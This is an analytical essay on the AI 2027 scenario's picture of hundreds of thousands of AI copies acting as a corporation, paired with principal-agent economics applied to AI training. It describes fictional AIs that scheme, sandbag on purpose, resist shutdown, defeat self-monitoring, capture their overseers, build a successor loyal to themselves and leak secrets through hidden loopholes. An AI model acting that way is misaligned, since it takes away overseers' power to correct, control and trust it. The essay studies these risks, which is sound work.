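# The company of AI copies inside OpenBrain: AI 2027's organisational analogy examined

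## The workforce of AI copies in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a scenario about the near future of artificial intelligence. It starts in mid-2025 and splits into two endings in October 2027. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the field and hands more and more of its research to AI models. By September 2027 in the story, hundreds of thousands of copies of a single model do almost all of that research. *AI 2027* calls these copies a "corporation-within-a-corporation" and gives them aims that OpenBrain never chose.

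Much of AI 2027's story of how humans lose control relies on treating many AI copies as an organisation. Whether that analogy works depends a good deal on what a copy is, how many of them OpenBrain runs, how fast they think, and what they still have to wait for.

### Authors, status and dates

AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked at OpenAI before founding the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit in Berkeley that forecasts AI development. He wrote the scenario with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. They published it on 3 April 2025. They wrote one period, asked what would happen next, wrote that, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started over. About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the text.

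In the web edition of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project calls the scenario its best guess and says it aims for predictive accuracy, while granting that the scenario is one of many possible futures. These claims are in some tension, since every added detail makes a story less likely to come true as written. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland accepted this trade-off. He said the team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and thought a specific hypothesis was worth having even if it was unlikely.

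AI 2027 also becomes less confident in its forecasts at later dates. Up to the end of 2026, it mostly extends existing trends in computing power and test scores. For 2027, it says progress could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than it describes. Every figure about hundreds of thousands of copies falls in this less certain period.

The year in the title has caused the most misunderstanding. In November 2025 the team added a note saying that 2027 had been their modal year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that their medians were somewhat later. The mode is the single most likely year, while the median is the year by which the chance reaches one half. The median falls later than the mode when a forecaster gives a lot of probability to slow outcomes. Alexander had written much the same at the launch, so the note was not a retreat. In *Introducing AI 2027*, the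 announcement on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that Kokotajlo's median had already slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, and that other members of the team had later ones. He suggested reading the result as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means roughly a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

The AI Futures Project forecasts when a milestone it calls the Automated Coder will arrive. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines this as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved to late 2029 before *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) brought it forward to mid-2028. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own scenario and estimated that real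 progress on measurable quantities was about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. By August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated it at 70 to 90%.

The latest forecast, from November 2026, is a much bigger jump. The evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR is right, AI is now speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which is five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development down. This is roughly an AI that a company would choose alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate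 all white-collar work arrives before 2028. The scenario has the superhuman researcher arriving in August 2027, so their forecast is now closer to the scenario than it was when they published it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research and has no bearing on whether that automation leads to superintelligence, a step that may need data from fields outside AI. That seems right, but it weakens the case for the scenario's endings more than the case for its workforce, because the inner corporation takes shape around the time of the superhuman researcher, before the disputed step.

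### Copies, the Spec, neuralese and shared memory

OpenBrain stands in for whichever company is in the lead. AI 2027 places OpenBrain's rivals, including the Chinese company DeepCent, three to nine months behind. OpenBrain numbers its models from Agent-0 to Agent-5.

OpenBrain writes these models a "Spec", a document that sets out the goals, rules and principles that are supposed to guide their behaviour. Real companies have such documents too; Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Agent-1's Spec combines a few vague goals, such as assisting the user, with a long list of specific dos and don'ts. OpenBrain trains the model to memorise the Spec and reason about it, but cannot look inside the model to confirm that the training worked. Its staff can only observe that the model seems to be following the Spec so far.

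A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. In the scenario, Agent-2's file is about three terabytes. A company that loads the file onto its servers once has one running copy, and with enough chips it can run a hundred thousand. All copies of a model share the same weights, and so have the same skills and trained dispositions. They differ in the task each one has and the material it is working with at the moment.

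The way the copies think and remember changes in March 2027, with Agent-3. Conventional language models do long reasoning by writing it down. At each step, the model passes vectors, which are lists of several thousand numbers, through its layers from first to last. Later steps can look back at some of this, but the results from the last layers can reach the first layers of the next step only through a token, which is a word or a piece of a word. AI 2027 calculates that if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, one token carries log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, about as much as one number in the vector. If the model instead feeds the whole vector back to its early layers, it passes on potentially more than 1,000 times as much information. AI 2027 calls this medium "neuralese". People cannot read it, so they have to ask the model for a translation or study the vectors with whatever tools they have.

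Agent-3 also stores its memories as bundles of vectors in memory banks, whereas older AI agents kept text notes. Some banks last only for one task. Others serve all the agents that work for a particular person or company, or that do a particular type of job, so every programming copy can draw on what any other programming copy has stored.

According to AI 2027, no leading company was known to have built neuralese into its best models as of April 2025. It guesses that this is because neuralese makes training less efficient. In much of training, a model can predict many words of a known text at once, but with neuralese it has to go one word at a time, which wastes hardware. AI 2027 expects the trade-off to look much better by April 2027. If the AIs that first automate AI research still reason in mostly faithful English, it says, misalignment would be much easier to notice and the story would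 be "importantly different and more optimistic". Much of what makes the corporation of AI copies opaque to its owners therefore depends on the forecast about neuralese.

### The workforce through 2027

In January 2027, with Agent-2, every OpenBrain researcher in effect manages a small AI team, and the company's algorithmic progress (improvement from better methods rather than more chips) is three times as fast as it would be without AI. The number of AI copies becomes large from March.

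| 2027 | Model | Copies | Speed relative to a human | Copies × speed | Algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Agent-3 | 200,000 | 30x | 6 million | 4x |
| June | Agent-3 | 250,000 | no single figure | – | 10x |
| September | Agent-4 | 300,000 | about 50x | 15 million | about 50x |

The number of AI copies overstates how many colleagues, in the human sense, the company has gained. AI 2027 equates the 200,000 copies in March with 50,000 of the best human coders running at 30 times human speed, or four copies per coder. A footnote gives a different ratio, in which each artificial coder is the equivalent of roughly eight copies, some of which may be smaller specialised models doing subtasks.

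In March, OpenBrain keeps its human engineers because Agent-3 is still poor at deciding what to study and which experiments are worth running, a skill AI 2027 calls research taste. By June, most of the humans can no longer contribute much. When one of them proposes an idea, the AIs often reply immediately that they tested it in depth three weeks ago and found it unpromising. The 250,000 copies write, test and ship code on their own, and pass results up a chain of command. AI 2027 describes a giant corporation of AIs inside OpenBrain, "complete with subdivisions and managers". Removing the humans altogether would still slow research by half.

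Agent-4 arrives in September. A single copy, even running at human speed, is already better at AI research than any person. With 300,000 copies running at 50 times human speed, OpenBrain has the working hours of 15 million people who never sleep. Each copy does a year of thinking in 365 ÷ 50 = 7.3 days, which AI 2027 describes as a year passing every week inside the corporation of AI copies.

Algorithmic progress speeds up only about 50-fold, although the copies do the work of 15 million people. That is at least 5,000 times the labour of a technology company of 3,000 people, the kind of firm to which AI 2027 likens OpenBrain in early 2026. Experiments limit the gain. To improve an AI model, a researcher has an idea, writes the code, trains a test model on a great many chips, reads the result and picks the next idea. Faster researchers shorten every step except the training run, whose length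 depends on the chips. In June OpenBrain spends 6% of its computing power on running the copies and 25% on experiments. Running more copies would take chips from other uses, and extra researchers are of little use if they have to wait for the same chips. AI 2027 also attributes about half of ordinary AI progress to better methods and half to growth in computing power. The copies speed up only the first half, so June's tenfold gain in algorithmic progress makes AI progress as a whole about five times faster.

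In the table, the labour supply (copies times speed) grows two and a half times from March to September, while the gain in research speed grows more than twelve times. The difference has to come mostly from the quality of the copies, above all from better choices about which experiments to run on the scarce chips, though AI 2027 does not draw this conclusion. The workforce in the scenario is vast, but in AI 2027's model better copies speed up research more than another hundred thousand of the old ones would.

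A similar bottleneck may already be visible in real companies. Tadepalli thinks more computing power for experiments is a likely driver of the acceleration METR found at Anthropic. Computing power, the copies' scarcest input in the story, would then be an important cause of the real speed-up too.

The number of copies rises again in the endings. In one, OpenBrain runs 400,000 copies of Agent-5, all connected by a global memory bank, whereas each of Agent-3's banks served one customer or one type of job. In the other, the slowdown ending, the figure is half a million copies of Agent-4. That is well above the 300,000 given for the same model in September, but the comparison with a company depends on the order of magnitude, which is the same.

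The two endings diverge in October 2027, when a leaked memo reveals signs that Agent-4 is working against OpenBrain, and a committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using it. In the race ending, they keep using it because they fear DeepCent, which is two months behind. Agent-4 then builds Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's aims rather than follow the Spec, and humans permanently lose control. In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, first by cutting the copies off from their shared memory, and humans remain in charge.

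## Why the authors treat the copies as one organisation with its own aims

Both endings depend on what Agent-4 wants. But Agent-4 is hundreds of thousands of running copies, and none of them has to want anything beyond finishing its own task. The authors use an argument about training to justify treating these copies as an organisation with aims. The steps of the argument are spread across the main text, an appendix on alignment and several footnotes, so their order has to be partly reconstructed.

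### From team scores to a collective that tries to survive

The argument starts in March 2027, when Agent-3 is still weak at research taste and at coordinating in large groups, so OpenBrain builds new training exercises. In the older exercises, one AI received some chips and a list of experiments to code up, and OpenBrain graded it like an engineer. In the new ones, a copy gets a few hundred chips, an internet connection and some research challenges, and must work with a thousand other copies to make progress. The more impressive the joint result, the higher the score. Agent-4, which starts out as a copy of Agent-3, trains on a much bigger version of these exercises. The AI Futures Project describes "giant virtual corporations of Agent-4 copies" that work on long tasks, mostly in simulations but sometimes on real AI research.

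Training of this kind strengthens whatever behaviour led to a high score. If a copy hoards chips, or defends its own line of work when the team would do better to drop it, the team's score falls and training makes that behaviour rarer. The copies share their weights, so the change affects all of them. The authors do not spell this step out, but they seem to need it, because this shared training is what would make a thousand copies behave like colleagues rather than separate contractors.

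AI 2027 says that individual copies of Agent-4 end up with no drive to preserve themselves, because copies stop and start all the time in ordinary research and one that resisted shutdown would "gum things up". The collective does have such a drive, according to the authors, and so do "medium-sized subdivisions within it". Both try to survive and to gain influence and resources, for much the same reasons as companies, bureaucracies and nonprofits do. Surviving and growing helps an organisation achieve its other aims, and organisations that don't try to do so tend to be outcompeted.

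The argument from usefulness works for almost any goal. But something must hold that goal on behalf of the whole collective, and it is not obvious what would if no copy cares about its own survival. The best answer is in a footnote about Agent-5, which lists the activities that filled Agent-4's training and that Agent-4 came to value. These include research, coding, impressing automated graders and "strengthening and optimizing the Agent-4 collective". If so, the collective does not need a separate mind, because each copy cares about the collective rather than itself, and this preference is part of the weights they all share.

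The argument from competition requires rivals, and the authors are much vaguer on this point. Human companies have many rivals, and companies that neglect their own survival go bankrupt. Divisions inside the collective might compete similarly for chips, and those that pushed for growth would then end up with most of the chips. But Agent-4 as a whole does not belong to a population of similar collectives. Its rivals are DeepCent's model, the humans at OpenBrain and its own future successor. Competition therefore explains the divisions' ambitions better than the collective's. The case that the collective has ambitions of its own rests mostly on the argument from usefulness.

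### Where the collective's other aims come from

AI 2027's account of the copies' other aims begins with a model that OpenBrain has successfully trained to act as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Further training on long, difficult tasks then weakens this identity. For example, the model can stop counting a convenient turn of phrase as a lie, or come to treat lying as acceptable when a task requires it.

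A model's own aims can also begin as means to other goals. Suppose training teaches the model to gather information, accumulate resources and flatter people, because these help with many tasks. At first the model reasons each time that it is doing these things to be a better assistant. That reasoning takes computing time and sometimes gets in the way, so training gradually removes it. The model keeps doing these things, but now for their own sake.

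By September, Agent-4's main drives include writing code that works, spotting problems quickly and budgeting computing power well. Training has also reinforced less explicit drives towards curiosity, knowledge and power. "Power" here means the ability to accomplish many different goals. In research, it might just mean getting more chips, but the authors suggest the drive could carry over to settings where it would look more like power-seeking in the usual sense.

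The authors are not very confident about the AIs' specific goals. In the AXRP interview, Lifland recalled giving them a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, and said any single guess about an AI's goals was unlikely to be right. The team worked out the progression of goals at a whiteboard, asking at each point in the story what the AI was trying to do and why. When the host, Daniel Filan, asked about the forecast of misalignment, Lifland said the team had probably settled on it because it was their median view from the start.

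The low figure weakens the argument about the collective less than one might expect, because a collective with quite different goals would still find chips and influence useful. The argument would be much weaker if training did instil the Spec, since a collective that had really adopted its rules would presumably accept limits on its own growth. The story therefore depends more on the general forecast that training fails to instil the Spec than on the particular drives that replace it.

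### "Agent-4 thinks"

By September, people at OpenBrain have started saying "Agent-4 thinks that" to mean the whole collective. The authors do the same for the rest of the story and justify it in a footnote, arguing that the collective is "much more homogenous than any human organization" and does not have internal factions "to nearly the same extent". As an example, they say that individual copies do not mind being shut down.

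The example is reasonable, because a good deal of office politics is about pay, promotion and keeping one's job. A department facing closure fights partly because its members would suffer, and copies with no stake in their own survival lack that motive. But people also form factions because they know different things, work on different problems or honestly disagree about what would be best for the organisation, and identical weights do not obviously prevent any of this.

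The footnote gives a reason to expect factions. If medium-sized subdivisions try to preserve themselves and expand, and may have to compete to do so, they sound a lot like factions. The authors claim only that Agent-4 has fewer factions than a human organisation, so the footnote doesn't quite contradict them. Still, "Agent-4 thinks" is a safer phrase when all the divisions would agree than when one division's growth comes at another's expense.

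The copies' speed makes it harder to treat them as one organisation with its own aims. At 50 to 60 times human speed, the Agent-4 collective lives through eight to ten years in two months, and the AI Futures Project says in a footnote that new ideas can spread, mutate and evolve in that time. Agent-5 runs at about 200 times human speed, so it lives through about 100 years in half a year. In another footnote, the authors add that institutions can rise and fall and new ideologies can form in that century. Yet they also call Agent-5 a "near-perfect hive mind". Perhaps its global memory bank spreads each new idea so quickly that all the copies change their minds together, but the authors do not say so.

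Kokotajlo went further than the footnote in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. He imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs, and counted this as "basically 10 minds" that would decide almost everything. This treats all the copies of a model as a single mind, which is a stronger claim than treating them as an organisation. An organisation has to pass information around, supervise its members and settle their disagreements, and a single mind would have much less of this to do. *AI 2027* describes the copies in both ways, but more as a single mind as the models get stronger.

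### From Agent-2 to Agent-5

The models become less aligned and better at organising with each generation. Agent-2 is mostly aligned, though it is somewhat sycophantic (it tells people what they want to hear) and repeats OpenBrain's party line where there is one. Large organisations made of Agent-2 copies are "not very effective". This matters for the homogeneity argument because copies of Agent-2 share their weights just as copies of Agent-4 do, so shared weights are evidently not enough to make an organisation work. In the scenario, the copies also need training in teamwork, and the vector-based shared memory that arrives with Agent-3 presumably helps.

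Agent-3 is misaligned but not plotting against anyone. It is honest only about things the training process can check, and otherwise tries to look good to its overseers. The authors describe it as avoiding trouble and doing its job, without thinking much about what it wants in the long run. They also say the Agent-3 collective does "sort of try" to align Agent-4 to the Spec.

Agent-3 fails for much the same reasons as OpenBrain's own employees. It cannot reliably tell success from failure, and the decision-makers are too reluctant to give up performance for safety. Agent-3 is also worse at alignment research than at making AI more capable, because OpenBrain has given it plenty of training in capabilities work and hardly any in alignment. It has also absorbed the optimism of a company that dismisses worries as "doomerism". None of this requires bad intentions, and a human organisation could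 fail in the same way.

AI 2027 calls Agent-4 adversarially misaligned, meaning that the collective understands that its aims differ from OpenBrain's and is willing to scheme to achieve them. It wants to keep doing AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid shutdown. It hardly considers human preferences, much as people hardly consider those of insects in most of their plans, although the authors think it quite plausible that a real Agent-4 would care about people to some extent.

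Most of the time, Agent-4 still does what OpenBrain asks. Its training has left it with an impulse to start coding whenever it gets a problem, and if it stopped being useful, the humans would notice and train the change away. It deliberately underperforms only on selected work, including capabilities research that would lead to its replacement and the small part of alignment research that might succeed or expose its scheming.

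Agent-4's main project is building Agent-5. Agent-4 would like a successor that shares its values, but its drives conflict and it does not know which of them are its "real" goals. It therefore postpones that question and gives Agent-5 a single goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 is meant to gather power and remove threats so that the Agent-4 collective can keep growing and flourishing in whatever way it turns out to want.

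Agent-5 does not simply inherit Agent-4's aims. On AXRP, Lifland mentioned the view that a successor might come to value survival and power under the same training pressures, so that Agent-4 would hardly have to do anything. Filan replied that these goals refer to whoever holds them, so an Agent-5 that valued its own power might want to take over from Agent-4. Lifland agreed that the easy explanation probably does not work for this story. Agent-4 has to make its successor loyal to a different collective, and the authors explain this mainly by the enormous research effort it can put into the problem.

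### The comparisons and what they explain

In its early chapters, AI 2027 compares AIs to individual workers. Agent-1, for example, is like a "scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management". Once the copies work in large groups, the scenario uses several comparisons with organisations, in which OpenBrain has different roles.

| Comparison | Role of the copies | Role of OpenBrain | What it explains |
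|---|---|---|---|
| Corporation within a corporation | Inner company | Outer company | How many copies can divide up research and do it without humans |
| Superorganism | A single organism | None | How the whole can want to survive when its members do not |
| CEO facing regulation | CEO | Author of the rules (the Spec) | Why Agent-4 mostly complies with rules it does not believe in |
| Firm capturing its regulator | Firm | Regulator | What Agent-4 is trying to do to OpenBrain |
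| Staff facing a board | The company's staff | Board of directors | Why the humans in charge can barely follow the work |

The corporation analogy mainly describes the copies' productive capacity. It first appears with Agent-3, which is not scheming, so the word "corporation" does not by itself imply hostile aims. The AI Futures Project adds that a corporation of AIs has advantages over human ones, such as being able to copy and merge its workers. "Superorganism" appears in the appendix on alignment, where the authors need a name for the entity that has the goals. Biologists use the word for ant and bee colonies, and it suits a collective whose members are expendable, but it is little use for describing managers or chains of command.

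AI 2027 compares Agent-4's attitude to its Spec with a CEO's attitude to regulations. Agent-4 likes succeeding at tasks and pushing AI forward, and it treats the rest of the Spec as an annoying constraint. Similarly, a CEO who wants profit might obey most regulations but cut a few corners and dream of the day when someone scraps the rules. A footnote extends the comparison to lobbyists, and to lawyers who find convenient readings of the law. The authors warn before this passage that they risk anthropomorphising.

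AI 2027 has Agent-4 stay inside OpenBrain, whereas many earlier stories about misaligned AI had it escape. Staying fits the strategy of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firm it oversees. Lifland credited Kokotajlo with pressing the case for staying. On AXRP, he argued that an escaped AI would have few chips, because the leading companies control most of them, and would fall behind the AIs still inside. An AI that stays can use the company's chips, gradually take over its decisions, and eventually advise the government. Lifland thought an AI would have the strongest reason to escape if it could not align its successor, since it would then lose out either way.

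OpenBrain's humans are to the AIs what the board is to OpenBrain. They are formally in charge of work that they do not do and can no longer follow. Because the comparison is about knowledge, it would hold even if Agent-4 were perfectly loyal, just as a board can lose track of an honest company.

An 80,000 Hours video about the scenario adds a comparison with the Volkswagen Group. Its narrator, Aric Floyd, says he does not think the company is alive, but does think it wants less regulation. Anyone who prefers, he adds, can say that the copies act as though they have goals. The example makes it easier to talk about a collective's aims without claiming that it is conscious, but it does not show that copies of Agent-4 would have a common aim. Volkswagen's owners, managers and legal duties push it in roughly one direction, while the copies' common aim would have to come from training.

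The organisational comparisons are also weakest when applied to training. A regulator can fine a company and a board can dismiss a CEO, but neither can directly change what the CEO wants. OpenBrain constantly tries to do this to its models. AI 2027 uses comparisons with family life to explain why it does not work. Agent-3 may be like a teenager who has learned to smile and nod through lectures on morality, so more lectures change very little. Agent-4 is like an adult who grew up in a religion and no longer believes, with the Spec as the old rituals and commandments. Agent-5 is like that person's child, raised without the religion.

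### What happens inside the collective

*AI 2027* tells a story about a corporation but contains very little about how the corporation runs. It gives the Agent-3 organisation managers but does not describe what they do. They might assign tasks, check results or choose between competing proposals, and each of these would give them a different kind of influence. They could even be ordinary copies with a different prompt.

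AI 2027 comes closest to describing how the copies are managed in a footnote about computing power. Agent-3 decides how much effort to put into each task, based on the task's importance and difficulty. It can then think for longer, plan further ahead, make several attempts and keep the best, or start more copies. This describes a budget, but "Agent-3" means each copy as well as the whole, so the footnote leaves open who ranks the tasks and what happens when two divisions both think theirs is the most important.

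The same problem affects the biggest decision in the race ending, Agent-4's choice of a goal for Agent-5. AI 2027 says that Agent-4 "decides to punt on most of these questions". Hundreds of thousands of copies are working on the project, and Agent-4's drives conflict with one another. A division that works on interpretability could easily weigh those drives differently from one that manages chips. AI 2027 does not say whether the copies vote, defer to a leading group or all reach the same answer separately, and it depicts no dispute between divisions. The open conflicts and bargains between AIs in the story involve different models, as when Agent-3 reports suspicious signs in Agent-4.

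It is also unclear who knows about the scheme. During training, OpenBrain uses some copies of Agent-4, along with copies of Agent-3, to monitor and grade other copies of Agent-4. In a human company these would be the internal auditors, and one of them might reveal the scheme. AI 2027 says that self-oversight "quietly fails", and concedes in a footnote that a more careful set-up might have solved the problem, but it does not explain why no monitoring copy reports the others. If every copy shares the same aims, none of them would want to, but then the explanation depends entirely on the collective being homogeneous.

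In one case, AI 2027 gives some of the copies a duty of their own. In December 2027, OpenBrain runs small clusters of Agent-5 on extra-secure machines for officials who handle classified information, and specially trains these copies to keep secrets. A human organisation might well end up with divided loyalties in this situation, but Agent-5 has built in hidden loopholes that let the copies pass useful secrets back to the collective. AI 2027 settles the question of loyalty by giving the copies a way to communicate, and assumes that they would still want to use it.

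## The economic view: delegation to a better-informed agent

Economists have studied for half a century what happens when someone delegates work that they cannot fully watch. They call the person who delegates the principal and the person who does the work, such as an employee, a lawyer or a chief executive, the agent. Their theory assumes much less than AI 2027's account of a collective with aims of its own. It applies whenever the agent's interests differ somewhat from the principal's and the agent knows things that the principal doesn't. OpenBrain is already in that position in mid-2027, although Agent-3 is not plotting against anyone.

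### Hidden action, hidden information and rent

In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) define an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and leaves some decisions to the agent. If both look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. The resulting costs are what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on reassuring the principal, and the value the principal still loses because some decisions go the agent's way. The principal generally cannot eliminate all three. A careful principal will therefore stop adding monitoring once another dollar of it would save less than a dollar, and accept the remaining loss. This is sensible if the loss is padded expenses, but much less so if the decisions that go the agent's way might include the design of the next model.

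Jensen and Meckling also give a reason to distrust the phrase "Agent-4 thinks". They write that the firm "is not an individual" and compare its behaviour with that of a market, where the outcome depends on many people's conflicting aims. Agency costs arise at every level of a firm, because even a chief executive cannot perfectly control the divisional vice-presidents. If the copies of Agent-4 share their aims, most of these internal costs disappear, and the collective is closer to the single agent of textbook models than any human firm is. If they don't, OpenBrain is dealing with 300,000 separate agents. Applying a single-agent model to the whole collective therefore assumes that AI 2027's view of it is correct.

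An agent can know more than its principal about its own actions or characteristics. With hidden action, or moral hazard, the principal sees the result but not what the agent did, so a bad result might come from laziness or bad luck. Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo (2016) explain in *Moral Hazard* that a contract cannot usefully specify effort if no court could tell whether the agent had made it. With hidden information, the agent knows something relevant before the deal, as the seller of a used car knows its faults. OpenBrain faces both problems. It cannot follow how Agent-4 does its research, and it could not tell beforehand whether the model had adopted the Spec.

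Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, analysed how a principal should pay an agent whose actions it cannot see. A contract could penalise the wrong action if the principal could see it, but when only the result is visible, pay has to depend on the result, and the agent bears some risk for things beyond its control. Holmström proved that any additional signal about the action, however noisy, is valuable if it is free to collect and reveals something that the result does not. In one of his examples, a repairman's pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. If the employer can find out which component failed, the repairman need not lose money over a part outside his control.

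Readable reasoning would give OpenBrain a signal of this kind, and so would a tool that decoded even part of the neuralese. By Holmström's argument, switching to neuralese deprives the owners of information they could have used, whether or not the model is misbehaving.

### A bonus that works and a bonus that fails

A small example shows where the agent's gain comes from. The goldmine and its output figures come from *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026). Success brings the owner 2,000 and failure 500. If the miner idles, the chance of success is 1/3, so the mine yields 1,000 on average. Hard work raises the chance to 2/3 and the average to 1,500, but the effort costs the miner 30. (The paper puts this cost at 10 and the minimum bonus at 100, but a cost of 10 requires a bonus of only 30.) The owner sees whether there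 is gold but not how hard the miner works. The miner will accept any deal that leaves them no worse off, and has no savings to pay a fine.

A fixed wage gives the miner no reason to work, because the miner receives it either way. Suppose the owner offers a bonus *b* for success. Working is then worth 2*b*/3 − 30 to the miner, and idling *b*/3. Working is at least as good if *b*/3 ≥ 30, so the bonus must be at least 90. At 90, the owner expects to pay 60 for work that costs the miner 30. The other 30 is the agency rent, which the miner gets only because the owner cannot see the work.

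More generally, if work costs *c* and raises the chance of success from *p* to *q*, the smallest sufficient bonus is *c*/(*q* − *p*) and the rent is *pc*/(*q* − *p*). The rent is large when work makes little difference to the result. If work raised the chance only from 1/3 to 1/2, the owner would have to offer 180 and the rent would be 60. The rent also depends on the miner having no savings, since a miner with savings could pay 30 up front for the job. Better information reduces the rent too. Suppose an inspector has an even chance of noticing an idle miner, who then forfeits any bonus. In the original mine, a bonus of 60 is then enough and the rent falls to 10.

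So far, even after paying the rent, the owner makes 1,440 on average, compared with 1,000 with no bonus and 1,470 if the owner could watch the work and pay exactly what it costs.

Now suppose that, for a cost of 5, the miner can fake a success so well that the owner always pays.

| What the miner does | Miner's gain from bonus *b* | Miner's gain at *b* = 90 | Owner's average profit at *b* = 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
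| Idles | *b*/3 | 30 | 970 |
| Works | 2*b*/3 − 30 | 30 | 1,440 |
| Fakes success | *b* − 5 | 85 | 910 |

Faking leaves the miner *b*/3 + 25 better off than working, so the miner prefers faking to working at every bonus, and the gap grows with the bonus. The miner idles if the bonus is below 7.50 and fakes if it is above. Since no bonus gets the miner to work, the owner would do better to offer none and make 1,000.

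The scheme can work if an auditor detects enough of the fakes. Suppose the auditor catches a fake with probability *d*, and the miner then gets nothing. Faking is now worth (1 − *d*)*b* − 5, and working is at least as good if *b*(*d* − 1/3) ≥ 25. If the auditor catches a third of the fakes or fewer, no bonus is large enough. If the bonus is 90, the auditor has to catch about 61% of the fakes.

Faking can also be a matter of degree. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) considers an owner who values only real effort *e*₁ but measures *e*₁ + *e*₂, where *e*₂ is manipulation. A stronger reward produces more of both, so the owner should offer a weaker reward than if the measure captured only real effort, and the easier manipulation is, the weaker the reward should be. Suppose, for illustration, that real effort costs the agent *e*₁²/2 and manipulation costs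 *e*₂²/(2*m*). The best reward is then 1/(1 + *m*) of what it would be if manipulation were impossible. That is a half if manipulation is as easy as real work (*m* = 1), and a tenth if it is nine times easier (*m* = 9).

Holmström gives two examples of real organisations with this problem. The bank Wells Fargo measured its branch managers' performance every day and kept raising the sales goals, until some of them opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. The bank earned about $2.6 million from these accounts but paid $185 million in penalties, and it lost thousands of employees and eventually its chief executive. In Atlanta, investigators found cheating on the 2009 tests at 44 of 56 schools, where teachers and principals had corrected pupils' answers. The results had shown extraordinary gains and losses within a single year, which more careful cheats would presumably have avoided.

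### From pay to training

OpenBrain trains Agent-4 rather than paying it. Unlike a wage, a training score changes the model directly, whether or not the copy wanted the score, but the arithmetic is much the same. In the mine, honest work succeeds two times out of three and faking succeeds every time, so training that rewarded reported finds would strengthen faking more often than digging. This can happen without anyone planning it, if the model happens to produce work that looks better than it is and the grader misses the difference. A more capable model will probably produce more of this work. Agent-3 is honest only where training can check, as one would expect from such a process.

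Training can also go wrong without any faking. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an agent who divides attention between several tasks, such as a teacher who should teach both basic skills and creative thinking. If the school can test only basic skills, a bonus for test results draws the teacher's attention away from creative thinking. If the unmeasured task is essential and the two compete directly for the agent's time, the best contract may be a fixed wage, even though the school can measure the other task perfectly well. OpenBrain does the opposite by training its models hard on capabilities research, where results show up in test scores, and neglecting alignment research.

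A school can pay a fixed wage more easily than AI training can reproduce one. Teachers on fixed wages still teach, partly because people generally like doing some work, and they already know how. Training has to teach the model its skills as well as direct its efforts. If OpenBrain stopped rewarding research results, it would remove the bad incentive, but the model would also lack much of its research ability.

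Another of Holmström and Milgrom's results applies better to AI. They find that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another, so that strong rewards for the first do not distort the second's work. An AI company could train one model intensively on capabilities research and use a different model, without that training, for alignment. In the scenario, Agent-4 works on both. The alignment model may not be capable enough, however, if much of a model's research skill comes from the training it is supposed to avoid.

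The same theory covers the case OpenBrain hopes for, in which the agent already shares the principal's objective. The best reward for results is then zero, because the agent does the right thing without one. A model that had really adopted the Spec would be such an agent. Economists usually take the agent's preferences as given and look for the best contract, whereas OpenBrain is trying to create the preferences. It has to do so with scores that have the same weaknesses as a bonus.

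### Whether AI is a special case

The honest miner's rent is 30, and even the faker costs the owner only 90. Neither sounds like the end of human control. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson based his argument on the modest size of such costs. He was replying to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had described a future in which AI systems pursue whatever people can easily measure, systems that seek influence spread, and humans gradually lose control.

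Hanson told Christiano that this fear didn't fit the large literature on agency problems. He thought it plausible that rents and losses grow roughly in proportion to the activity, so that a principal who gets twice as much value from an agent also loses about twice as much. Christiano's fear requires losses to grow so much faster than benefits that people end up worse off, and Hanson knew of nothing in the literature to support this. Economists' models typically assume that agents are perfectly rational, and so infinitely smart, yet still produce limited rents. He gave the example of a twelve-year-old monarch who needs agents to manage the kingdom. He thought it far from obvious that the child would do worse with smarter agents, and suspected the opposite. He granted that AI might be special, but thought the burden of proof was on anyone who called it radically different.

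Christiano answered that economists would usually treat a smarter agent as a better-informed one, since a fact that the principal cannot work out is hidden in practice. Hanson replied that only some kinds of information cause trouble, such as information about the agent's own ability and effort, and that smarter agents have no obvious reason to hold more of it. Both could be partly right in the mine example. The owner gains if the miner gets better at digging, but if the miner gets better at forgery, the auditor catches fewer fakes, and once the auditor catches only a third of them, no bonus works. The outcome depends on the agent's skill at faking compared with the auditor's skill at detecting fakes. A generally smarter agent would probably be better at forgery as well as digging.

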